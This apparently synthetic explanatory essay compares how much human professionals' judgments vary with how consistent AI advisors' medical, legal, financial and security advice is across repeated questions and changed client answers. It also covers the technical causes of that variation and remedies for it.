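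English negligence law allows for disagreement among competent doctors. In *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957), a patient suffered fractures during electroconvulsive therapy, a psychiatric treatment that causes a seizure. The doctor had not given him a muscle relaxant, and doctors disagreed about whether to use one. The judge told the jury that a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion accepts the practice, even if other doctors oppose it. The jury found for the hospital.

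A responsible body of medical opinion can be small. In *De Freitas v O'Brien* (1995), the Court of Appeal accepted a practice that only about 11 specialists supported, out of more than 1,000 surgeons in the relevant fields. The court refused to decide the question by the number of supporters, so a doctor can disagree with nearly the whole profession without being negligent.

In *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997), the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, added the requirement that expert opinion have a logical basis and that the experts have weighed the risks and benefits. A judge can reject a common practice that fails this test, though the court expected this to be rare.

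The rules are stricter about what doctors must tell patients. Since *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), doctors in the UK have had to tell patients about a treatment's significant risks and any reasonable alternatives, whether or not other doctors would have done so. But in *McCulloch v Forth Valley Health Board* (2023), the Supreme Court held that courts should still use the *Bolam* test to decide which alternatives are reasonable. Two doctors can therefore offer the same patient different options and both meet the legal standard.

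This approach protects patients from advice that no responsible doctor would defend. It does little to reduce ordinary disagreement among doctors, and a court considers a case only after someone has suffered harm and sued.

US sentencing law also allows a range of outcomes, though in principle it tolerates less disagreement. Section 3553(a)(6) of the federal criminal code requires judges to consider the need to avoid unwarranted disparities between similar defendants. This is one of several factors, and Congress didn't specify how much disparity is too much. In *Gall v. United States* (2007), the Supreme Court held that an appeals court can't overturn a sentence just because it would have chosen a different one. The sentencing guidelines contain numerical ranges, but these have been advisory since 2005.

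### Second readers

In many European screening programs, two radiologists read every mammogram. If they disagree, a third radiologist or a group discussion settles the case. This procedure may not make radiologists agree more often, but it gives each woman one answer that depends less on any single reader.

Suppose each radiologist is right 90% of the time and their errors are independent. Two radiologists will disagree on 18% of mammograms. If a third decides those cases, the final answer will be right 97.2% of the time, and two teams working this way would disagree on only 5.4%. The real benefit is smaller because radiologists tend to find the same mammograms difficult. Elmore's trial with pathologists suggests that it shrinks further if the second reader knows the first one's conclusion. A rule that requires only a second signature may therefore achieve less than one that requires independent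 reading.

The usual standard for melanoma is diagnosis by a single pathologist. In the German study, the hospital that required a second pathologist to confirm every melanoma disagreed with the expert panel much less than the others did, but it also used additional tests. Haggenmüller and colleagues recommend that at least two pathologists assess each case independently, with a third party or extra staining if they differ. They acknowledge there may not be enough pathologists to do this. They also cite a large breast screening trial in which radiologists with AI support found cancers at a similar rate to standard double reading, with substantially less work.

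### The judge who tossed a coin

In 2007 Virginia's Supreme Court permanently removed Judge James Shull from office, partly because he had decided a hard child custody case by tossing a coin. The ruling also dealt with his conduct towards a woman in another case. *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, 2025) recounts the coin toss and quotes a legal scholar who ranks this "among the most serious forms of judicial misconduct".

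Courts are far more tolerant of judges who reason their way to opposite conclusions. US federal appeals courts usually decide cases in panels of three, and a judge who disagrees can publish a dissent without facing discipline for it. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme count about 13,000 moderately long decisions on federal law since 1950 in which the panel split two to one.

The objection to a judge deciding between parents by coin toss is that a judge must decide for reasons connected to the case. The losing parent can challenge a mistaken reason on appeal, but a coin toss provides no reasoning to challenge. This objection applies even though a fair coin favors neither parent. It doesn't rule out all chance in the courts, since many assign cases to judges at random, and the assignment can change the result considerably.

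Appeals and precedent can also make later decisions more consistent. When an appeals court settles a legal question, lower courts in its area must follow the ruling in similar cases. If two appeals courts interpret federal law differently, the Supreme Court can take a case to resolve the conflict. Appeals and precedent work best for questions that recur in the same form, such as what a statute means, and less well for the length of a criminal sentence, because the facts always differ somewhat and appeals courts defer to the trial judge.

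Written reasons have a similar limitation. Federal judges must explain their sentences, in writing if they go outside the guideline range. An explanation can expose a factual error or an unlawful consideration. But two judges can give equally careful reasons for very different sentences, and the gap between judges widened after 2005 despite the duty to explain.

### What financial advisers must check

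Financial advisers in many countries must give suitable recommendations, meaning ones that fit the client's goals, finances and willingness to take risk. European Union rules require investment firms to take reasonable steps to ensure that the information clients give is reliable, including checking it for obvious inaccuracies and contradictions. The EU's markets regulator, the European Securities and Markets Authority, also warns firms in its guidance not to rely too heavily on clients' assessments of themselves. If a client claims to be an expert investor but has never owned a share, the adviser should ask about it.

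These rules require a client's own answers to be consistent with each other, but they do not require two advisers to recommend similar portfolios to that client. Checking for contradictions also will not identify a client whose answers fit together today but would be different next month. *Same Person, Different Advice* points out that regulators wrote the rules for questionnaires that feed into transparent formulas. It proposes that a suitability assessment should report how much the recommendation would change if the client answered again, but does not claim that current rules require this.

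Since 2020, Regulation Best Interest has required brokers in the United States to have a reasonable basis for believing that a recommendation is in the client's best interest, and not to put their own interests first. Two brokers could both satisfy this duty while recommending that the same client put quite different proportions of their money in stocks.

Such duties can leave advisers a lot of discretion. The advisers in the Canadian portfolio data had to collect information about each client's circumstances and risk tolerance under "know your client" rules, but a client's share of stocks still depended heavily on the adviser. The rules may have prevented some extreme recommendations, but the study had no comparison group of advisers working without them.

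### Is there a numerical limit on disagreement?

None of these rules sets a numerical limit on how much two professionals' advice to an ordinary client may differ. The pass marks come closest, because people who agree with the same answer key must also agree with each other to some extent. If two insurance reviewers judge the same cases and each gets at least 90% right, each is wrong on at most 10%, so they must give the same answer on at least 80%. With a pass mark of 80%, the guaranteed agreement falls to 60%.

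That guarantee covers only the test cases, which have an agreed answer. It doesn't cover a borderline mole or a choice between two reasonable treatments. The rules also don't require testers to measure occasion noise separately by showing someone the same case twice.

A regulator could use a noise audit to set a limit on how much professionals' judgments differ, without knowing the correct answers. For example, it could require that two underwriters' premiums for the same file typically differ by no more than 10%, the figure that executives expected.

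## Does an AI advisor give the same advice when asked the same question again?

Researchers who want to measure occasion noise in a pathologist have to wait months before showing the same slide again, and hope that the pathologist has forgotten it. With an AI advisor, anyone can paste the same text into a fresh session and compare the answers. Researchers have done this with questions about medicine, law, money and computer security. Current models usually give the same answer again, but they contradict themselves much more often on close calls, where a client may have the most reason to ask for advice.

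### Hospital decisions and ethics cases

*Variation in Large Language Model Recommendations in Challenging Inpatient Management Scenarios* (Landon, Savage and colleagues, 2025) tested six AI systems on four short cases. The researchers wrote the cases about decisions on which hospital doctors often disagree. One case was a man with heart failure whose hemoglobin had fallen to 6.9, just below the common transfusion threshold of 7. In March and April 2025, the researchers put each case to each system five times through its public website, using default settings and a fresh session each time. The table shows how many of a system's five answers to a case matched its most common answer.

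| | Transfuse today? | Restart blood thinner after a bleed? | Discharge despite a worse kidney test? | Give a temporary blood thinner around a procedure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenEvidence | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| GPT-4o | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| o1 | 5 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 4 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| Grok 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |

The five answers were unanimous in 12 of the 24 combinations, split four to one in six, and three to two in the other six. Overall, two sessions with the same system on the same case disagreed 25% of the time. In each three-to-two split, six of the ten possible pairs disagreed, so two doctors who each asked once would probably have received opposite recommendations.

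Some of these reversals were smaller than they look. Landon and colleagues recorded "I would lean toward" and "I would definitely" as the same recommendation, so a system that went from leaning slightly toward one option to leaning slightly toward the other could count as having reversed itself. But none of the systems mentioned that the cases were uncertain, so a doctor who asked only once would have had no reason to suspect that the next answer might differ.

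OpenEvidence, a medical system trained on biomedical literature, was the only one that never changed its recommendation. Its answers were short and confident, and Landon and colleagues warn that such answers can hide uncertainty. Gemini gave the same answer all five times in the discharge case, but it consistently misapplied the definition of acute kidney injury.

Newer models did better in *Variation in Medical Ethics Recommendations Across Large Language Models* (Mitsuyama, Watanabe and colleagues, 2026). The researchers wrote 60 brief ethical dilemmas, each ending in a yes-or-no question about a proposed action. They gave each dilemma three times to each of five models at temperature 0, which switches off the deliberate randomness in a model's choice of words.

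| Model | Same answer in all three runs | Share of answers that were yes | Median confidence the model stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 42% | 0.75 |
| Llama-3-8B | 100% | 17% | 0.80 |
| GPT-5 | 95% | 39% | 0.82 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 90% | 39% | 0.95 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 85% | 44% | 0.85 |

The figures for Claude exclude one case that it refused to answer in all three runs. The models' stated confidence was a poor guide to whether their answers would change. Gemini stated the highest confidence but changed its answer on six cases, while Claude stated the lowest and never changed. Llama-3-8B, a small, older model, also never changed its answers, perhaps partly because it answered no almost every time.

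The higher stability doesn't prove that newer models are more consistent. Landon and colleagues left each system at its default settings and chose only close calls, whereas Mitsuyama and colleagues used temperature 0 and rated 17 of their 60 cases as easy. An answer also has fewer chances to change over three runs than over five.

### Appeals that divided the judges

In the largest legal test, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme took 500 appeals on which three judges had split two to one and condensed each into five paragraphs, with changed names and the best arguments for both sides. They then asked three models which party should win, repeating each question 20 times at temperature 0. Claude 3.5 picked different parties across the 20 runs on 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o on 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4%. They also tried 50 questions on OpenAI's o1, which doesn't allow temperature 0, and its answer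 varied on 14 of them.

These percentages overstate how often two clients would hear conflicting advice, because a single different answer out of 20 makes a question unstable. GPT-4o and Gemini gave the same answer to many of their unstable questions in nearly every run. If a model names the same party in 95% of sessions, two clients will get conflicting answers about 10% of the time. Such a question has a 64% chance of being counted as unstable after 20 runs but a 14% chance after three, so the legal and ethics results can't be compared directly.

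A legal expert who read pairs of contradictory answers found no unsound analysis in any of them. The answers differed only in how much weight they gave each argument. One case depended on whether a restriction on commercial speech went further than necessary, and each of the three models answered yes in some runs and no in others. A lawyer who checked one of these answers might find no mistakes and not realize that asking again could produce an answer favoring the other side.

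The three models were mostly unstable on different questions. All three were unstable on only 24 of the 500 questions, though that is about twice as many as chance alone would produce. The difficulty of a case therefore explains only part of the instability, and a question that is a close call for one model may be easy for another.

These models date from 2024, and no one seems to have published a rerun on current ones. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) reports a narrower test, in which three newer models each graded 15 Thai bar exam answers three times at temperature 0. Claude 4.6 Opus gave the same marks every time, but the marks from Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro varied, with average standard deviations of 0.25 and 0.39. Grading an essay is different from advising a client, but the result shows that temperature 0 still doesn't guarantee identical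 output.

AI advice is more consistent on legal questions with clearer answers. Sillberg, Kemell and colleagues (2026), in *TESSA*, asked ChatGPT, running GPT-5, 100 questions about complying with the EU's AI Act, three times each. They also tested TESSA, their customized version of the same model. On a scale where 1 means no meaningful variation, ChatGPT scored 0.976 and TESSA 0.969. A lawyer judged that only about 70% of each system's answers matched the expected ones, so both systems were much more consistent than correct.

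### Advice on money and computer security

Financial advice often contains numbers, so researchers can measure how much it changes as well as how often. In *AI Financial Advice*, Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026) had about 1,000 Americans describe their finances and write their own requests for advice on spending and investing. They sent each person's text to GPT-5.2 five times to measure how much the advice varied.

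Across the five runs, the standard deviation for the median person was 6.5 percentage points for the recommended share in stocks and $3,220 for recommended yearly spending. If the recommendations follow a bell curve, two sessions would differ on average by about 7 percentage points in stocks, or $7,000 of a $100,000 portfolio, and by about $3,600 in yearly spending. Half of the people would see larger average differences.

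A small part of this variation came from the measurement. GPT-5.2 answered in ordinary prose, such as a suggestion to invest 15–25% of one's pay, and a second model converted the prose into exact figures. When Choukhmane and colleagues converted the same advice five times, the standard deviations were 1.6 points and $335. Because variance is the square of the standard deviation, the conversion accounts for roughly 6% of the variance in the stock recommendations. Nearly all the rest came from GPT-5.2 writing different advice.

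*Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild* tested five models on 270 real requests for advice about computer security and privacy, giving each model every request ten times at default settings. The table compares the models' consistency with the average quality of their answers, which three AI models scored from 1 to 10.

| Model | Prompts answered consistently | Average quality |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 | 97.4% | 6.71 |
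| GPT 5.5 | 97.0% | 8.67 |
| Gemini 3.1 | 94.4% | 8.52 |
| Claude 4.7 | 92.2% | 8.47 |
| Qwen 3 | 89.6% | 7.90 |

Llama 4 was the most consistent model and gave the worst advice. One of its answers included the false claim that Google Workspace can delete inactive accounts automatically.

The test for consistency was fairly lenient. A program scored how well the main sentences in every pair of answers supported each other, and a prompt passed if the average score was above 0.5. Ten answers could therefore pass even if a few pairs conflicted. The researchers also found contradictions between answers that had each scored at least 9 for quality. When they asked Claude 4.7 whether HTTPS, the secure form of web connection, makes a site safe, one answer listed two guarantees, encryption and validation of the site's domain, while another described encryption as the only guarantee.

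### Close calls and settled questions

Models change their answers most often when they are close to the boundary between two options. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) shows this with a model called Jev, which estimates the probability that a piece of text meets a given criterion and answers yes if the probability is high enough. When Jev judged each item in a chemistry test set five times, about 3% of its verdicts changed at least once, all on items where its average probability was between 0.4 and 0.6. Its probabilities also moved slightly on most other items, but not enough to change the verdict. Pathologists also contradict themselves most often on moles near the boundary between two classes.

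This helps explain why the legal and hospital studies found so much instability, since both deliberately chose cases on which experts disagree. Landon and colleagues note that earlier repeat tests, most of which used questions with a single right answer, generally found more consistency than theirs. Similarly, *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) ran 12 models as automated judges five times at temperature 0 and found at least 95.5% agreement for every model.

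How consistently an AI answers depends on the model as well as the question. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) had eight models judge the persuasiveness of online arguments, each argument three times. GPT-5.5 gave the same judgment all three times in 89.8% of cases, compared with 58.5% for MiniMax-M2.5.

A model can also give different answers to a question that has a settled answer, if it doesn't reliably know that answer and has to guess. *Small Models Exhibit Limited Answer Consistency in Repetition Trials* (Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues, 2026) reports on models that were asked multiple-choice questions with official answers, including medical exam questions, ten times each. Small models typically answered only 50% to 85% of the questions consistently, and medium-sized models seemed to do much better.

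Even the best models are sometimes inconsistent on questions that most people find easy. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 simple questions, arranged in groups of four close variants. The top five models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 86% when they had to be right across repeated tries and all the variants in a group. These five models could do the tasks, since they solved every group when they needed to succeed only once in four tries.

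Much of this fall is arithmetic. A model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, will be right four times in a row only 89% of the time. The test also used questions that at least one model had already got wrong, so ordinary simple questions should cause fewer failures. Of the wrong answers, 73% involved reading an image, which matters less for text-only advice.

### How a model chooses its words

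A language model writes an answer one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it calculates a score for every possible next token, turns the scores into probabilities and picks a token at random according to those probabilities. Temperature controls how strongly the model favors the likeliest tokens:

probability of a token ∝ exp(score / temperature)

At temperature 1, the model uses its original probabilities. Lower temperatures shift probability towards the most likely token, and at temperature 0 the model always picks that token.

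Suppose a medical recommendation depends on a single token, either "restart" or "wait". The table shows how often the model would pick the more likely answer in a close call, where that answer has a probability of 60%, and in a clear case, where it has a probability of 95%.

| Temperature | Close call | Clear case |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 55% | 81% |
| 1 | 60% | 95% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 99.7% |
| 0.1 | 98% | over 99.9% |
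| 0 | 100% | 100% |

At temperature 1, two clients asking about the close call would get the same recommendation 52% of the time, compared with about 90% for the clear case. At temperature 0, each case would in theory get the same recommendation every time, but a client asking about the close call could no longer find out by asking again that the model had almost recommended the opposite.

A real recommendation usually depends on many tokens. Each new token becomes part of the text the model uses to choose the next, so an early random choice can affect everything that follows. An answer that starts with the danger of another bleed may continue differently from one that starts with the danger of a stroke.

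Clients often can't change the temperature, and even developers sometimes can't. OpenAI doesn't let users set it to zero for GPT-5.2, and it fixed o1's temperature at 1. If the provider allows it, a developer can instead set a seed, the starting number for the program that makes the random choices. The same seed produces the same sequence of random numbers, but it doesn't prevent small numerical differences in the model's calculations, as *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains.

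### Why temperature 0 can still give different answers

Computers store most numbers to a limited precision and round after each calculation, so the result of adding several numbers can depend on the order. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and has to add 100, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4. If it adds them from left to right, it first gets 100.4, which it rounds to 100. The same happens with the next two numbers, so the final answer is 100. If it adds the first two and the last two separately, it gets 100 and 0.8, which add up to 100.8 and round to 101.

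The order in which a processor adds numbers can change because of other people's requests. AI companies run models on graphics processors (GPUs), which handle many requests in a batch to save time. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple case in which a processor has to add four numbers for each request. With only one request, the processor splits the four numbers between two units and then combines the two partial sums. With four requests, it gives each unit whole requests, and the unit adds each request's numbers from left to right. The result for the same client question can therefore differ in its last digits.

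These differences are usually too small to matter. But if two tokens have almost equal scores, a tiny change can affect which one scores higher, and the rest of the answer may then differ.

Researchers at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, quoted by the software developer Willison, identified the changing number of requests a server processes together as the main cause of this variation. They point out that it affects other kinds of processors as well as GPUs. A server may do exactly the same calculation every time it receives the same batch of requests, but a client can't control who else is asking a question at that moment. Another common explanation is that the GPU's parallel units finish in an unpredictable order. This can happen, but according to *God Does Not Play Dice* (2026), the operations that cause it are uncommon when modern language models write answers.

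A second session may also run on different equipment. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) cites evidence that the number and type of GPUs, and the precision with which they store numbers, can change a model's answers even if it always picks the most likely token. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme suspected that differences between servers were one possible cause of their legal results, but they couldn't check because the companies don't reveal enough about how they run their models.

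### Model updates and memories of earlier chats

Advice can also change because the developer has updated the model. Developers often offer an alias, a name that always points to the newest version. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* used the alias "jev-latest" and did not record which version answered in its main tests. The researchers could infer the version with some confidence only because a separate stability test on the same day had recorded version 1.13.0 for all 2,250 requests.

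An update doesn't necessarily change a model's advice overall. Choukhmane and colleagues repeated their analysis with GPT-5.6 Terra, a later OpenAI model, and found similar average recommendations. They also calculated that a saver would need the same level of risk aversion, 5.3 on a standard scale, to choose what either model recommended. But the advice to individual clients can change a lot even when the averages are similar.

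The material an advisor consults can change too, even if the model stays the same. The commercial models in the security study could search the web, and a search may return different pages on different days. Some of the resulting changes in advice are desirable, such as when the law in question has changed.

Some AI advisors also remember earlier conversations. Landon and colleagues made sure this feature was off, and Choukhmane and colleagues sent independent requests, so their results describe advice to first-time clients. With memory, a returning client might get steadier advice because the model has access to its earlier recommendations. But two clients who ask the same question could get different answers because of something one of them mentioned months ago.

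Stored memories may be helpful if the information is still true. *STALE* (2026) tested whether models could tell when their stored memories were out of date, and all of them scored well below 60% overall. An advisor that remembers a client's old job may consistently base its advice on a salary the client no longer earns.

### Making the calculations repeatable

Engineers can remove the effect of other people's requests by making the processor add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. Thinking Machines Lab did this and got identical output in 1,000 runs, but its first version took about 62% longer. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how the developers of SGLang, a program for running language models, built on this work. They cut the slowdown to about 34%, according to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026).

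Making one client's answers repeatable can slow the server for every client who shares it. *LLM-42* (2026) measured a server that produced 931 tokens a second for 11 ordinary requests. When just one of the 11 needed repeatable output, the whole batch had to use a slower method, and the speed fell to 415 tokens a second. The paper proposes that the server generate text quickly, check it with a repeatable calculation and redo any part that fails. The server would check only requests that need repeatable answers, so a provider could reserve the process for uses such as medical advice.

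Zhao and colleagues found a faster way to make a whole server's answers repeatable. Their system reads each client's question separately, then fills any empty places in the batch to keep it the same size while the model writes. In one test with 32 requests, each step of writing took 19.4 milliseconds with ordinary software, 88.4 with the fixed order of addition and 32.6 with their method. The system also ties the random numbers to the request, so a client who repeats a question with the same seed gets the same answer even at temperatures above zero. The answer may still change if the provider changes the model, the hardware or the software.

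A close call is still close when the model's calculations are repeatable. If the model gives "restart" a 60% probability but a particular seed produces "wait", every client who sends exactly that text with that seed will be told to wait. This is like tossing a coin once and telling everyone the same result. A client who adds a comma may get the other answer. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) argues against enforcing identical outputs at all, on the grounds that variation is a valuable part of how these models work.

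### Fixed versions and stored answers

A company that builds an AI advisor can avoid silent updates by requesting a specific version of a model instead of the newest. The security researchers, for example, used a version of GPT 5.5 dated April 23, 2026. Fixing the version makes it possible to repeat a test later, but the answers can still vary from session to session for the other reasons. The company also misses improvements and has to move its clients to a new version if the developer withdraws the old one.

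A company can keep using the same version of a model while updating the reference material it draws on. For TESSA, a program collects possible changes in AI regulation, and people review them before adding them to the advisor's reference material. A company could use the same arrangement to record why the advisor's advice changed on a particular date.

A simpler method is to store each answer and return it whenever someone sends the same question again. This costs very little, and identically worded questions always get the same answer. But few clients describe a problem in exactly the same words, and if the company matches questions by meaning instead, it may give a client an answer meant for someone whose situation differs in an important detail. A stored mistake also reaches everyone who asks that question until somebody corrects it.

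Stored answers can make a model look more consistent than it is. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* reports a small check in which a model called Luna judged 82 items twice, with stored responses bypassed the second time. Its two judgments agreed on 71 items (86.6%). Reusing the stored responses would have produced 100% agreement.

### Asking several times and taking a vote

An AI advisor can privately answer a question several times and give the client the most common recommendation. The table shows how likely two clients are to get the same advice on a yes-or-no question, assuming the sessions are independent.

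| Share of single answers that match the most common one | One answer each | Majority of 5 | Majority of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 52% | 57% | 74% |
| 80% | 68% | 89% | 99.9% |
| 95% | 91% | 99.8% | over 99.9% |

Voting helps least where the model is most inconsistent. When it is split 60 to 40 on a question, using five answers costs five times as much as using one but raises the agreement between clients by only 5 points. For numerical advice, the advisor can instead average several recommendations. Averaging five independent ones would cut the standard deviation of the stock advice from 6.5 points to about 2.9.

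Taking the majority of repeated answers can make a model's advice more stable without making it more accurate. If a model usually gets a particular question wrong, the majority answer will be wrong even more often than a single answer. In the legal test, taking the majority of 20 answers would have removed most of the contradictions, but Claude 3.5 and GPT-4o agreed with the court in only about 53% and 54% of their answers, and Gemini 1.5 in 46%.

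*Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) suggests testing how a model behaves before deciding whether to use a single answer or a vote among several. On 120 new items, the strategy chosen from earlier measurements beat the alternative.

A doctor or client can also repeat a question without any help from the provider. Landon and colleagues recommend that doctors consider doing this or consulting more than one model. Someone who sees the answers split three to two at least learns that the recommendation was a close call, which they wouldn't learn from an advisor that reported only the majority answer.

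### Training a model to be consistent

Developers can also train the model itself to vary less. In *Information-Consistent Language Model Recommendations through Group Relative Policy Optimization*, Prabhune, Padmanabhan and Dutta (2025) tried this with requests for investment and job recommendations. In their training method, a model produces a group of answers, a formula scores each one, and training makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely in future. The researchers grouped prompts that meant the same thing and rewarded answers that were informative and varied little across each group of prompts.

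The trained model's answers varied less than the original's. But the experiment used a version of Llama-3 with only about one billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, so it is weak evidence of how well the method would work on the much larger models that most clients use.

The reward is also an imperfect measure of consistent advice because it relies on entropy, a number that describes how much information an answer contains. Two answers can contain equal amounts of information and still recommend different investments. A developer who wanted consistent advice would need to compare the recommendations themselves and also check them for accuracy.

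Training could be cheaper than voting in the long run because the developer pays for it once, while a vote adds to the cost of every answer. But someone has to decide which differences between clients the model should learn to ignore. Prabhune and colleagues want company policies and insurance terms to stay the same for everyone, but accept that health advice should depend on a patient's age or pregnancy. If the training groups two patients who need different treatment, the model will learn to give them the same advice.

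## Does AI advice change when only the wording or the client's answers change?

People who return to an AI advisor rarely send the same text twice. They reword the problem, leave out a detail, or answer a question about themselves differently. In finance, researchers have found that the advice changes far more when a client changes an answer than when the same text is sent again.

### The same household, two years later

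Financial advisers usually ask how much risk a client is willing to take. Interviewers for the U.S. Survey of Consumer Finances asked the same households this question in 2007 and 2009, with four possible answers ranging from no financial risk at all to substantial risk in the hope of substantial returns. In 3,712 households the same person answered both times, and 41% of these people changed their answer.

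*Same Person, Different Advice* used these answers to test seven AI models in October 2026. The researchers drew 800 households with at least $5,000 in financial assets and wrote a short profile of each, giving the client's age, education, income, net worth and savings. Each model received two versions of every profile, identical except that one included the client's 2007 answer and the other the 2009 answer. The model replied with the percentage of the client's financial assets to hold in stocks. As a control, the researchers sent the same version twice for 200 of the households.

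The table shows the average swing, the distance between the two recommendations, in percentage points.

| | All households | Households whose answer changed | Same text sent twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 10.5 | 24.1 | 1.0 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 12.9 | 27.4 | 2.8 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 13.8 | 32.2 | 1.0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 14.9 | 35.1 | 0.6 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 15.3 | 34.7 | 1.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 15.3 | 34.9 | 1.7 |
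| Mistral Large 4 | 16.3 | 34.3 | 4.2 |

The first column is lower than the second because it includes people who gave the same answer both times. For a client with $100,000, a change of 30 percentage points moves $30,000 into or out of stocks.

The model's random choice of words explains very little of this, since the swings were about the same size at temperature 0. They also stayed similar when the researchers rewrote the request in three ways, for example by telling the model to act in the client's best interest or by letting the client speak in the first person.

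The researchers used ratings from 171 people in Berlin and Basel, who rated their willingness to take financial risks from 0 to 10 in two interviews six months apart. Replacing the first rating with the second changed the advice by 11 to 18 points on average. A financial crisis fell between the interviews, so some people may really have changed their minds about risk. But the average rating hardly moved, and the researchers found similar swings in a calmer period.

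### How far should the advice move?

AI advice should change somewhat when the client's answers change, because it should fit the client's attitude to risk. But one answer is imperfect evidence of that attitude, since it can also depend on the client's mood or on what they read that morning.

Classical test theory, a branch of statistics that deals with imperfect measurements, offers a way to estimate how much of a changed answer to believe:

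lambda = (rho − R²) / (1 − R²)

Rho is the reliability of the answer, meaning the share of the variation in people's answers that reflects real differences in attitude. The researchers estimated it from the correlation between the 2007 and 2009 answers, which was 0.47. R² is the share of the variation that the other facts in the profile can predict, which was 0.21. So:

lambda = (0.47 − 0.21) / (1 − 0.21) = 0.26 / 0.79 = 0.33

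Real attitude accounts for 47% of the variation in answers, and noise for the other 53%. Age, wealth and the other facts predict 21% of the variation, all of which must be real attitude because the facts can't predict random noise. The remaining 79% is made up of 26 percentage points of real attitude and 53 of noise. So when a client's answer differs from what the facts suggest, about a third of the difference is likely to be genuine.

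The best estimate of a client's attitude to risk starts from the level predicted from the client's facts and moves a third of the way towards the client's answer. On a scale from 1 (no risk) to 4 (substantial risk), if the facts suggest 2 but the client answers 3, the estimate is 2.33. If the client answers 2 next time, the estimate falls by a third of a level, to 2. An advisor that would recommend 27 points more in stocks for each level of real willingness should then recommend 9 points less.

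To test whether the models were already discounting the answer in this way, the researchers told them that answers to the risk question were very reliable, and measured their response again. Five models responded almost exactly as before. The two Claude models had been discounting a little, since their original responses were 77% and 89% as strong as their new ones. The models' actual swings were 2.4 to 3.3 times as large as they would have been if each model had discounted the answer by the formula.

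Calling the swings excessive requires five assumptions:

- The answer is the client's attitude plus noise, and the noise is unrelated to the attitude.
- The noise is also unrelated to the other facts in the profile.
- The recommended share in stocks rises in a straight line with the answer and the facts.
- The correlation between the two answers measures their reliability.
- A model that hears that the answer is very reliable responds as it would to the client's true attitude.

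The assumption about reliability is open to doubt because the crisis may have really changed some clients. If it did, their answers were more reliable than 0.47 suggests, and the advice should have changed more. The table shows how the conclusion depends on the reliability figure.

| Assumed reliability | Lambda | Actual swing divided by justified swing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.47 (two-year retest) | 0.33 | 2.4 to 3.3 |
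| 0.57 (six-month retest) | 0.46 | 1.8 to 2.4 |
| 0.68 (average for similar measures) | 0.59 | 1.4 to 1.8 |
| 0.80 | 0.75 | 1.1 to 1.5 |

Even assuming a reliability of 0.80, which is higher than the researchers know of for any single risk question, six of the seven models changed their advice too much, and only Claude Sonnet 5.5 was statistically compatible with the benchmark. The assumption about how models treat a reliable answer is harder to test, because a model could ignore the note and keep discounting the answer. But the measured swings of 10 to 16 points don't depend on any of the five assumptions.

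### Younger clients get less stable advice

The average swing was 20.4 points for clients under 40 and 10.0 for those aged 60 or over. Younger clients changed their answers more often (53% against 34%), and the models reacted more strongly when they did. The models recommended a moderate share of stocks to older clients, however willing they said they were to take risks. Among clients who rated their willingness at 10 out of 10, the average recommendation was 85% stocks for those under 40 and 55% for those aged 60 or over. That difference may be sensible, since older people have less time to recover from a loss, but it leaves less room for the advice to older clients to change.

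Poorer clients also had larger swings, 17.1 points in the bottom third by net worth compared with 11.2 in the top third. Much of this gap comes from age, because the poorer households were younger. Once the researchers held age, income and education fixed, they could no longer detect an effect of wealth.

### Warning the model or asking the client

A company could try to steady the advice by adding a warning to the model's instructions. One such warning said that answers to the risk question are not very reliable and that about four in ten people choose a different one a couple of years later. It reduced the swing by 4.0 to 8.7 points for six models and by 1.4 points for GPT-6.1 Sol.

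But the note also moved recommendations towards the middle. The average recommendation rose from 4% to 22% in stocks for clients who had refused all financial risk, and fell by 6 to 8 points for those with the two highest levels of risk tolerance. Discounting by the formula would have changed the average recommendation by only about 2 points. The 22% may be a useful correction for a client who ticked the wrong box, but it disregards the wishes of a client who meant to refuse all risk.

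In the Berlin and Basel group, the researchers also gave the models each client's answers to three questions about specific investments. For most models, this reduced the swings in advice, but it reduced the differences between clients by about as much. The added questions were not designed to measure the same attitude as the original risk question. In theory, averaging three equally good versions of that question would raise its reliability from 0.47 to 0.73, but nobody has tested whether this would make the models' advice more consistent.

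The most successful remedy was to ask the client about the discrepancy. For 200 households, the models saw both a previous answer and today's answer in three situations. In the first, the client repeated the previous answer. In the second, the client gave an answer one level away but, when asked, said they had picked the wrong statement. In the third, the client gave the same new answer but said the change was deliberate. A good advisor would ignore the mistake and respond fully to the deliberate change.

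| | Unwanted swing after a mistake | Response to a deliberate change, compared with advising at once |
|---|---|---|
| Model advises at once | 33.5 points | 100% |
| Model sees the warning about noise | 17.8 points | 52% |
| Model asks one clarifying question | 1.9 points | 112% |

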